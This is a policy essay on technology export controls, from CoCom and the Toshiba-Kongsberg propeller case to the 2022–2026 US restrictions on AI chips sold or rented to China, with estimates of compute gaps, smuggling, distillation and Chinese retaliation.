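The most notorious breach of the embargo began in 1980, when a Soviet trade organisation sought machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Wrubel traces the search to John Walker, an American spy whose ring had warned Moscow that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their noise. A small Japanese trading firm took the request to Toshiba Machine, in which Toshiba Corporation held a narrow majority. Toshiba Machine had refused such business before, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment to the Soviets, and its president told the export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to an investigation quoted in Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

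King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) reports that the Soviets paid $17.4 million for four milling machines that could shape propellers 30 feet across. Each machine was two storeys high and weighed about 220 tonnes. A milling machine cuts metal with a rotating tool, and it can make more complicated curves if it moves along several axes at once. CoCom banned the sale of machines with three or more axes. These had nine, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they had two. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls and labelled them as spare parts. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four smaller machines, which it disguised as drills.

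The United States took years to discover the sale and longer to get Japan to admit it. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), by a CIA officer who worked on the affair, reports that Washington first complained to Tokyo in 1986. Japan rejected that complaint and a second one, relying on information from Toshiba, and did not admit the violation until mid-1987. It then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, a ban that King's College London estimates cost the company more than $100 million in business. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Congress imposed its own sanctions in 1988, although President Ronald Reagan's administration had argued that they would do more harm than good.

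How much the machines helped the Soviet navy is much less certain. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. The CIA officer recalls that many people in the Defense Department were using and leaking the agency's findings to argue for more money for submarines, so they had a reason to make the damage sound serious. The Soviets had also introduced a quieter class of submarine in the late 1970s, before Toshiba Machine delivered anything.

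Toshiba Machine was one of several suppliers. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

### Why controls weaken

Lind and Mastanduno argue that export controls weaken over time as the lists of restricted goods grow, the target learns to evade the controls, and the allies quarrel.

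Export control lists grow because almost any advanced product has some military use, and politicians get the blame if a rival's army is found using Western equipment. When Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan in 1979, some rode in trucks from a factory that Western companies had helped to equip. In the 1980s the US Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Longer lists mean more licences to check, and they give foreign companies more reasons to cheat.

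CoCom's own list expanded from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in 1952, during the Korean War, but the members cut it to 118 by 1958, and it had 149 in 1976. The number of items is a crude measure, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole industry. Even so, the main expansion seems to have been in the American list. By the late 1980s the US Commerce Department's list had 214 categories, of which only 124 matched CoCom's. The allies could veto additions to CoCom's list but had no say over the American one.

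The Soviet Union evaded the controls on a large scale. The KGB set up a department for acquiring Western technology in 1963, and by the early 1980s it had about a thousand agents doing this work, including about 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. A CIA official testified in 1982 that the Soviets had obtained about 75 percent of their militarily significant Western technology through intelligence operations. Front companies did much of the buying. The Insider recounts that in 1983 customs officers in Hamburg seized 50 tons of parts for an advanced American computer, and ten days later Swedish officers found another 100 tons. The parts had first gone to a private firm in South Africa.

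The worst quarrel was over another pipeline, which European companies were helping to build in the early 1980s to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, Reagan banned American companies from supplying the project, and then extended the ban to European companies that used American technology. European governments told their firms to ignore the ban. "We have been deeply wounded by a friend," said Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually his closest ally. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, and the Soviets finished the pipeline.

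The decay was uneven. CoCom was most lenient in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better and members approved exceptions freely. After the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union, and the National Academies describe the 1980s as a time of renewal for the committee. Japan and Norway also strengthened their controls after the Toshiba case. The strictness of the controls seems to have depended more on fear of the Soviet Union than on the age of the rules.

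### The cost to the seller

A company that can't sell abroad loses money to competitors who can. Gallagher and colleagues connect Reagan's strict controls to a fall in American goods exports from 8.2 percent of national output in 1980 to 5.2 percent in 1986. The controls probably don't account for a fall that large. The dollar rose sharply in the first half of the 1980s, which made all American goods more expensive abroad, and less than 2 percent of American exports went to the communist bloc. Controls also complicated sales to friendly countries, but most exports did not need an individual licence.

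Congress still took the complaint seriously. In 1988 it barred the government from imposing unilateral national security controls on products that foreign companies also sold, as the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains. The costs are easier to see in individual industries.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government classed encryption software as a munition because it wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. When companies began building encryption into ordinary software in the 1990s, they generally had to make a weaker version for export. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in the US and 40-bit keys abroad.

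A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. The table shows how long the machine would have needed to try every key.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
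| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 120 billion billion years |

Foreign customers knew that the export versions were weaker. In 1997 Swedish politicians and officials learned that the export version of Lotus Notes, their email software, gave the US National Security Agency (NSA) part of every key. Customers could turn to many other suppliers. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, estimated in 1996 that the controls cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in sales.

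The rules were also hard to apply to software, which anyone could copy. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. The controls didn't cover printed books, so in 1997 PGP's supporters published the program's code in books, carried them to Europe and scanned more than 6,000 pages back into computers.

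Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer code was speech under the First Amendment and that the export licensing rules were unconstitutional. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. A judge in another case had sided with the government, so the courts never struck down the controls for the whole country. The Clinton administration had already moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries.

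The controls failed to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. They probably did delay its everyday use abroad, because most people never replace the encryption that comes with their software. The delay may have been very useful to the NSA, but it also left ordinary users exposed. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, which let attackers break into supposedly secure connections.

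### Commercial satellites

American satellite makers used to launch some of their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After two of these rockets exploded in 1995 and 1996, Hughes and Loral, two of the American companies, shared technical data with Chinese investigators. US intelligence reviews concluded that the data could also improve China's missiles, so Congress returned satellites to the munitions list in 1999. The State Department then required licences for every part, even screws, and for sales to allies.

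American satellite manufacturers quickly lost market share. Lind and Mastanduno put their share of the world market at 63 percent in 1998 and 41 percent in 2005. Gallagher and colleagues put it at 80 percent in the 1990s and 50 percent in 2006. Analysts define the market differently, but both sets of estimates show a fall of more than a third. European companies advertised satellites without American parts, which customers could buy without needing Washington's permission. China bought six satellites from European and Israeli suppliers in the early 2000s, at an estimated cost to the American economy of $1.5 billion to $3 billion.

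People disagree about how much of this decline the rules caused. The telecommunications boom collapsed soon after they took effect, and much of the commercial revenue that American manufacturers had expected never came. That slump could explain the fall in American companies' share only if they had depended more than their rivals on the customers who disappeared. European manufacturers were also improving and might have gained ground anyway. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, American space companies blamed export controls for roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales over four years. The companies had an interest in giving a high figure, but their estimate still comes to at most $500 million a year for the whole industry.

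China developed its own communications satellite, launched it in 2008 and began selling satellites to other countries affected by the American rules. The rules did achieve one of their aims. Most Western satellites contained American parts, so for years Chinese rockets launched very few of them. By 2013 Congress had decided the controls were too broad, and it let the president relax them for most countries but not China.

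### Armed drones

The rules for armed drones grew out of an agreement about missiles. In 1987 seven Western powers created the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members promised to rarely, if ever, sell missiles that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The same limit applied to unmanned aircraft, because they too could deliver nuclear warheads, and it covered the Reaper, America's main armed drone. The United States was also reluctant to sell smaller armed drones, and for years it supplied them only to a few close allies.

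China never joined the regime and was willing to sell. Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann found that 18 countries acquired armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of them bought from China. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered about 282 combat drones to 17 countries in roughly the decade to 2022, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France.

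Turkey, a member of the regime, failed to get armed drones from the United States and developed its own. Its best-known model, the Bayraktar TB2, carries about 150 kilograms, well below the limit. Turkey has since overtaken China in armed drone sales. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, credits Turkey with about 65 percent of sales since 2018, compared with 26 percent for China and 8 percent for the United States.

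American restraint was only one reason for this. A TB2 costs several million dollars and a Reaper about $30 million, so many buyers would have chosen the cheaper aircraft anyway. Turkey also wanted drones for its war against Kurdish militants. But some customers did turn to China because the United States had refused to sell to them. Jordan bought Chinese drones after such a refusal and put them up for sale a few years later. By the time the United States decided in 2020 to treat slower drones more leniently, other countries had most of the market.

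### Cooperation and denial

Gallagher and colleagues at the University of Maryland compared these attempts at denial with agreements in which countries share a technology under common rules. Their main example of such an agreement is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would eventually disarm. Only five countries are outside the treaty today. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that the cooperative methods were weaker than some people wanted, but "more stable and successful than denial-based controls on conventional technologies".

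The United States had earlier tried to keep nuclear weapons technology from other countries. In 1946 Congress made almost all information about it secret, even from Britain and Canada, which had helped build the first bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and Britain did so in 1952.

CoCom lasted too long to fit this conclusion easily. The Office of Technology Assessment already remarked on its "surprising longevity" in 1979, and it continued for another 15 years. Its members closed it in 1994 because the Soviet Union no longer existed, not because they could no longer work together. Gallagher and colleagues have a stronger case when they call denial less stable, since the allies argued constantly about what to ban and US policy kept changing.

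CoCom may also have lasted because it relied on cooperation among its members. Each member had a veto, could request exceptions and enforced the rules itself. When the United States tried to force its allies to go further over the Siberian pipeline, the attempt failed within a year. This supports a narrower version of the Maryland finding, that controls last when the governments that must enforce them have agreed to them.

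The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not show that the United States could have made a cooperative agreement with the Soviet Union about computers or machine tools. Both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries, and most of the countries that signed the treaty had no nuclear weapons programme to give up. Neither condition applied to computers or machine tools, which each superpower wanted for its own army.

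CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also shows that cooperation on export controls can survive without restraining anyone very much. It was founded in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia. Members share a list of sensitive goods and tell one another about their exports, but each decides for itself what to sell. Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the shared information to gather intelligence.

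## Have the controls on AI chips slowed China?

The American controls on AI that began in October 2022 targeted advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, a narrower range of goods than CoCom's long lists. Four years later China has far less compute than the United States, and the controls are a large part of the reason. It is harder to tell how much they have slowed Chinese AI itself, because China's best models have usually been less than a year behind America's.

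### Why chips are a chokepoint

AI developers need enormous numbers of chips. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000, and by 2030 a leading model could take millions, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's best chips, using fast memory from two South Korean suppliers and an American one. Printing the finest circuits requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping them to China since 2019.

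The United States applies its export controls to these foreign companies through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such technology or software. European governments had defied a similar American attempt over the Siberian pipeline, but in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan adopted their own restrictions on chipmaking machines, even though their companies lost sales in China as a result.

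### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the A800 and H800, which kept most of the power but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the data-exchange criterion and based the limits on processing power alone, so Nvidia could no longer sell either chip to China without a licence. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much less powerful but had plenty of memory, which made it better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

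In December 2024 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips use and added 140 organisations to the Entity List (Jones, 2026). A month later the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), Rhodium Group inferred that one aim of the rule was to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and among trusted partners. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

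Trump then changed course on China more than once. His administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and decided in July to allow them again. A group of security experts, including officials from his first term, called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter that Phenomenal World (2025) quotes. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from AI chip sales to China. Trump had first demanded 20 percent, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). In December he approved sales of the H200, a far more capable chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The following month the Commerce Department, which had normally refused licences for such chips, began to review applications case by case, with caps on shipments and testing by outside laboratories.

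A government that takes a share of the revenue from chip sales has a reason to approve them. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) call it a paradox that a White House so hawkish on trade was far more open than Biden's to selling leading AI chips to China.

### Rented compute and Megaspeed

Until November 2026 the controls mainly restricted where chips could be sent, not who could use them, so a Chinese company could legally rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example. The practice drew attention in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a strong model called Kimi K3. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August a US agency was working out how much compute Chinese firms rented this way.

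The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public can still comment. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

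A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a Chinese company, wherever the data centre is, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score in these units is the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip in 2022, scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train the strongest models.

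The rule treats linked data centres as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company.

Within days, the US government added Megaspeed and six related or similar firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. It will normally refuse licences to supply them. The government cited a "significant risk" that the firms would divert advanced chips but did not assert that they had done so, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. One of the seven, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia for the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a New York Times report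 cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The case raised doubts about enforcement. Rhodium Group recounts reports that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department. Commerce listed Megaspeed only after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Huang has since testified that Nvidia complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said it had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

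### How much compute China has

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI's growth, has tried to estimate China's compute from satellite images. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), it bought images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. It identified the cooling units on four buildings and worked out how much heat they could remove, which gave a capacity of 286 megawatts for the computers inside. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the three buildings that were already running.

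The estimate for Horinger is about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model. Together these would provide about as much compute as 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the range.

China trails the United States in AI compute because it doesn't have enough good chips, not because it lacks electricity or buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts Chinese data centre capacity of all kinds at more than 24 gigawatts and American capacity at 56. The United States therefore has about 2.3 times as much data centre capacity, a much smaller lead than it has in AI compute.

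*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), also from Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Nvidia will make about 6 million, and its B300 chip is roughly seven times as powerful as Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's chips will provide roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei's. Somala and Bye think Huawei is about four years behind and will still be about that far behind in 2030.

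Chinese companies have therefore relied heavily on foreign chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites an October forecast from the South China Morning Post that they would rent the equivalent of 1 million H100s abroad in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. An Ascend 950 does about half the work of an H100, so Huawei's output for 2026 is equivalent to about 750,000 H100s. If both estimates are right, renting gave Chinese developers more compute than a year of Huawei's production.

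Smuggling may have supplied a similar amount. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million of them. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, and their estimate relies partly on private sources.

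The public evidence comes from trade statistics. By value, China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records the first country a shipment goes to, while China records where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that passed through Malaysia would count as trade between the two only in China's figures. Much of this trade could be in ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could explain. They value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

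Leaks on this scale help explain why China had more compute than advocates of strict controls had hoped. Before Trump approved the H200, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, forecast that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if it banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any. IFP forecast that the ratio would fall below four if the United States allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's newest chips. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States actually has about six times as much compute as China, counting rented chips and those installed in earlier years.

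### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models trail the American frontier by far less than four years, despite a sixfold gap in compute. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the lag had averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. By August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China level with the United States and its allies in AI models but well behind them in chips.

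Supporters of the controls had expected the gap in AI capabilities between the United States and China to grow. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argued that it should widen as the controls increasingly held China back. A year later the gap looked narrower, if anything. But the forecast assumed that the controls would keep getting tighter, and Chinese companies had since rented chips, smuggled them and in some cases bought them with the US government's permission.

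The lag may now be growing. In *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, Parekh (2026) says the American lead is stretching from between three and six months to nine months. It is too soon to check this, since developers have hardly had time to train a new model under the November rule.

The companies themselves report delays. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the shortage of advanced chips was an obstacle for every Chinese developer and that Tencent's next model might take longer (Yicai, *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值*, 2026). Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). Sources at Moonshot told Reuters that the interval between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute.

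These statements are better evidence that the November rule hurts Chinese companies than the lag estimates are, because Tencent and Alibaba have no obvious reason to give their shareholders bad news. But the statements are mostly forecasts. Moonshot's statement describes a complete loss of overseas compute, but the rule does not cut off customers who are below the threshold or who get a licence. Tencent said its own cloud business had not yet suffered.

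### The crackdown on distillation

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. A source told Reuters that the delay was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times its size.

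OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to stop distillation mainly by watching for suspicious customers and closing their accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has used such accusations to argue for tighter export controls.

It is hard to credit the law with the delays of late 2026, because Chinese developers lost access to rented chips and to American models' answers at about the same time. They lost the chips through a government rule and the answers largely through private security work. The two losses also interact, since a developer that can't distil American models has to do more of its own experiments and training, which takes more chips.

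### Is China becoming self-reliant?

China wanted its own chip industry well before the controls. In 2014 the government started a $26.1 billion fund, aiming to lead every part of the industry by 2030, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing geopolitical boundaries*. The controls then gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy local products.

The main obstacle is lithography. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses an older type of lithography machine, so it can't fit as many transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, on a chip as TSMC can. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government hoped it would make chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Somala and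 Bye don't expect China to produce such machines until after 2030.

Huawei plans to get round the problem by making bigger chips, stacking layers of circuits from 2030, and linking 8,192 chips into a single system to make up for the weakness of each one. Each method has drawbacks. Bigger chips have more defects, and thousands of chips cannot all exchange data at full speed. Nvidia also plans to stack circuits, about two years before Huawei does.

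Huawei was less independent than its past sales figures suggest. By the end of March 2026 it had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B. Together these contain about 2.4 million processors, two in each 910C and one in each 910B. Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had unwittingly made more than 2 million of these processors for Huawei through an intermediary. If so, most of them could have been made in Taiwan rather than China. The November rule makes it harder for TSMC and other manufacturers to accept orders from unapproved chip designers with Chinese parent companies.

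Chinese chips have made more progress at running models than at training them. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a model on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. By December 2026 DeepSeek was reporting that Ascend 950 chips handled substantial live traffic for one of its models, V4.1 Flash. Lau told investors that Tencent's training would suffer for now, but that Chinese chips were fully able to run its models.

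This already gives a good deal of independence to a country that mainly wants to use AI throughout its economy, though it helps less if the country is trying to build the most capable model first.

### What tighter enforcement could achieve

Goujon and Reynolds, analysts at Rhodium Group, have estimated the possible effects of policy over the next few years. Their December 2026 scenarios compare the total AI compute in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

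Under robust enforcement, Washington restricts remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. Under a more transactional approach, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American compute, but only through large American cloud companies. Both scenarios assume that Washington ends smuggling and unregulated rental. The last column below expresses the 2030 gap as the amount of compute China would have for every 100 units in the United States.

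| Policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Chinese compute in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust enforcement | Weak | 12x | 17x | 6 |
| Robust enforcement | Strong | 12x | 5x | 20 |
| Transactional | Weak | 7x | 5x | 20 |
| Transactional | Strong | 7x | 3x | 33 |

Enforcement matters most at first. It doubles the gap in 2027 from 6x to 12x, because China can't build enough factories by then to replace the foreign chips it would lose. By 2030 China has had time to expand production, and the outcome depends much more on how well it does so.

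The spread is wider under enforcement because nearly all of China's compute would be domestic, so tripling domestic production would shrink the gap to about a third of its size. Under the transactional approach, China would have about 14 more units of compute in 2030, roughly the amount it would get from abroad, whether its own production is weak (20 units instead of 6) or strong (33 instead of 20). This foreign supply would partly offset weak domestic production.

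The table can also be used to test the claim that tight controls backfire. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Chinese production becomes strong only if the controls are enforced. China would then have 20 units in 2030 under either policy. The United States would be no better or worse off in 2030 for enforcing the controls, and it would have had a larger lead in 2027. For tight controls to backfire, Chinese production would have to exceed Rhodium's optimistic case, or the damage would have to come after 2030.

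How many months of lead would this buy? As the Internet Governance Project observes, people who once argued about whether chip controls could contain China now argue about how long they can delay it. Some round numbers give a sense of scale. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third each year, and that China's own compute triples each year. China's effective compute would then grow ninefold a year, and the time it needed to match the present American level would be:

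*lag in years = log(gap) ÷ log(9)*

A 3x gap in compute gives a lag in models of six months, a 6x gap about 10 months, a 12x gap about 14 months, and a 17x gap between 15 and 16 months. Each doubling of the gap adds just under four months. Distillation and published research would shorten these lags, and slower growth in Chinese compute would lengthen them. But the calculation shows how a country can have several times less compute and be only months behind in models, so even a very successful chip embargo may cause a shorter delay than its supporters hope.

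Rhodium Group expects the United States to improvise between the two policies rather than fully adopt either, partly because officials fear how China would respond.

### Chinese retaliation

China controls a chokepoint of its own. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, missiles and many industrial machines. Goujon and colleagues call its position in critical raw materials dominant.

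China has used this power more forcefully as American controls have grown. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some kinds of chip. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, one day after Washington extended the chip controls. In April 2025 it restricted seven rare earths, this time in response to Trump's tariffs. Within weeks Ford had to pause production at a Chicago factory for lack of magnets.

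The biggest confrontation began on September 29, 2025, when the Commerce Department extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which brought in thousands of subsidiaries. Ten days later, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths, a requirement that closely resembled America's foreign direct product rule. Trump and Xi Jinping met on October 30 and agreed to suspend both measures for a year.

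China forced the United States to shelve one of its broadest export controls after about six weeks. The controls on the most advanced chips stayed in place, so China's retaliation limited further controls but did not undo the earlier ones. China's restrictions on rare earth exports also have the same flaw as America's chip controls, because they push the other side to build its own supply. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Building a new supply of rare earths will take the United States years, as building a new supply of advanced chips will take China.

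### Denial or dependence

Amodei and his company, Anthropic, base their case for tighter controls mostly on timing. Anthropic has argued that the window for export controls "is now—not later", because powerful AI could emerge by 2027 and the first country to have it would gain a decisive advantage. China's chips are also at their weakest relative to America's in these years. David Feith, a former Trump official at the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Tighter controls would also support Amodei's call for pacing, because American developers can safely slow down only if China does too.

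Critics can answer that four years of controls left Chinese models only months behind, and that a few more months do not justify rare earth shortages and a hostile rival. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls strengthen Chinese developers' incentives to acquire American capabilities, because those incentives come from scarcity. Supporters reply that the controls leaked badly for most of those four years, so strict controls could do more than these did. The delays at Tencent and Moonshot are some evidence for this. How much a few months are worth depends on whether a short lead can be decisive, which nobody has settled.

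Huang would rather keep China dependent on Nvidia. Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs with its CUDA software and would have to rewrite them to switch to Huawei. If Nvidia leaves, those developers will spend their time improving Huawei's software instead, and Huawei will have the revenue to develop better chips, which it can then sell to the rest of the world. DeepSeek has already published the code it uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, so other developers can build on it.

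The most obvious objection is that American chips would also train Chinese AI. Barry (2026), in *How America Lost Its Most Important Defense Tech Habit*, counts six different ways the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Huang in an April 2026 interview. A more damaging objection is that China has to agree to be dependent, and when Trump allowed H20 sales again in 2025, Chinese regulators urged companies not to buy the chip. Huawei is also limited today more by how many good chips SMIC can make than by a lack of customers, so a Chinese company that buys from Nvidia may take very little business away from Huawei.

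Even so, events in November 2026 bear out part of Huang's argument. The new rule could disrupt Chinese developers' plans so quickly because they had come to depend on rented Nvidia chips. If they had already moved to Huawei chips, Washington would have had nothing to withhold. But such a threat is hard to repeat. Lau now expects every Chinese AI company to end up using domestic chips, and Tencent is adding to its own supply of them.

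## Does cutting off a rival push it to invent its own?

Tencent's president now expects all Chinese AI companies to end up using domestic chips, as critics of export controls have long predicted. In *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026), Jaya Wen of Harvard Business School warns that restrictions can bring about the inventions that governments want to prevent. A company has little reason to develop a component, or to try a local inventor's version, while it can import a better one. When a law stops the imports, the local inventor gains customers.

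But a cutoff can make invention harder. A company that loses American components may also lose its laboratory instruments and the American engineers it worked with, and if its sales fall, it has less to spend on research. Or it may not need to invent anything, because it can buy from another supplier. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose after the United States restricted sales to China.

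### How researchers measure the response

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), reports that Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patents a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022. Almost any group of Chinese firms would therefore have more patents after an export control than before it, even if the control had no effect.

To get round this, economists use difference-in-differences, the method behind the stem cell estimates. Suppose firms affected by a control go from 10 patents a year to 16, while similar unaffected firms go from 10 to 14. The affected firms would probably have gained four of their six extra patents anyway, so the estimated effect is two patents a year. Researchers can check that the two groups grew at the same rate before the control, but not that they would have kept doing so without it. This is a particular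 worry here because governments don't choose their targets at random.

### The China Rule of 2007

An American rule from 2007 provides an unusually good comparison group. In July 2006 the US Commerce Department proposed to restrict 77 categories of dual-use goods. After companies commented, officials reviewed each product's military value, how much of it American firms exported, and whether other countries sold it. They dropped 18 categories and restricted the other 59, including many kinds of electrical equipment and machinery. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) follows about 10,000 Chinese firms until 2013, comparing those that had imported any of the 59 restricted categories before 2007 with those that had imported only some of the 18 dropped ones.

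Exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that a product was for military use in China. Many could not work out which customers had military ties, so they avoided the risk by not selling. Affected firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so other countries did not make up for the lost supply.

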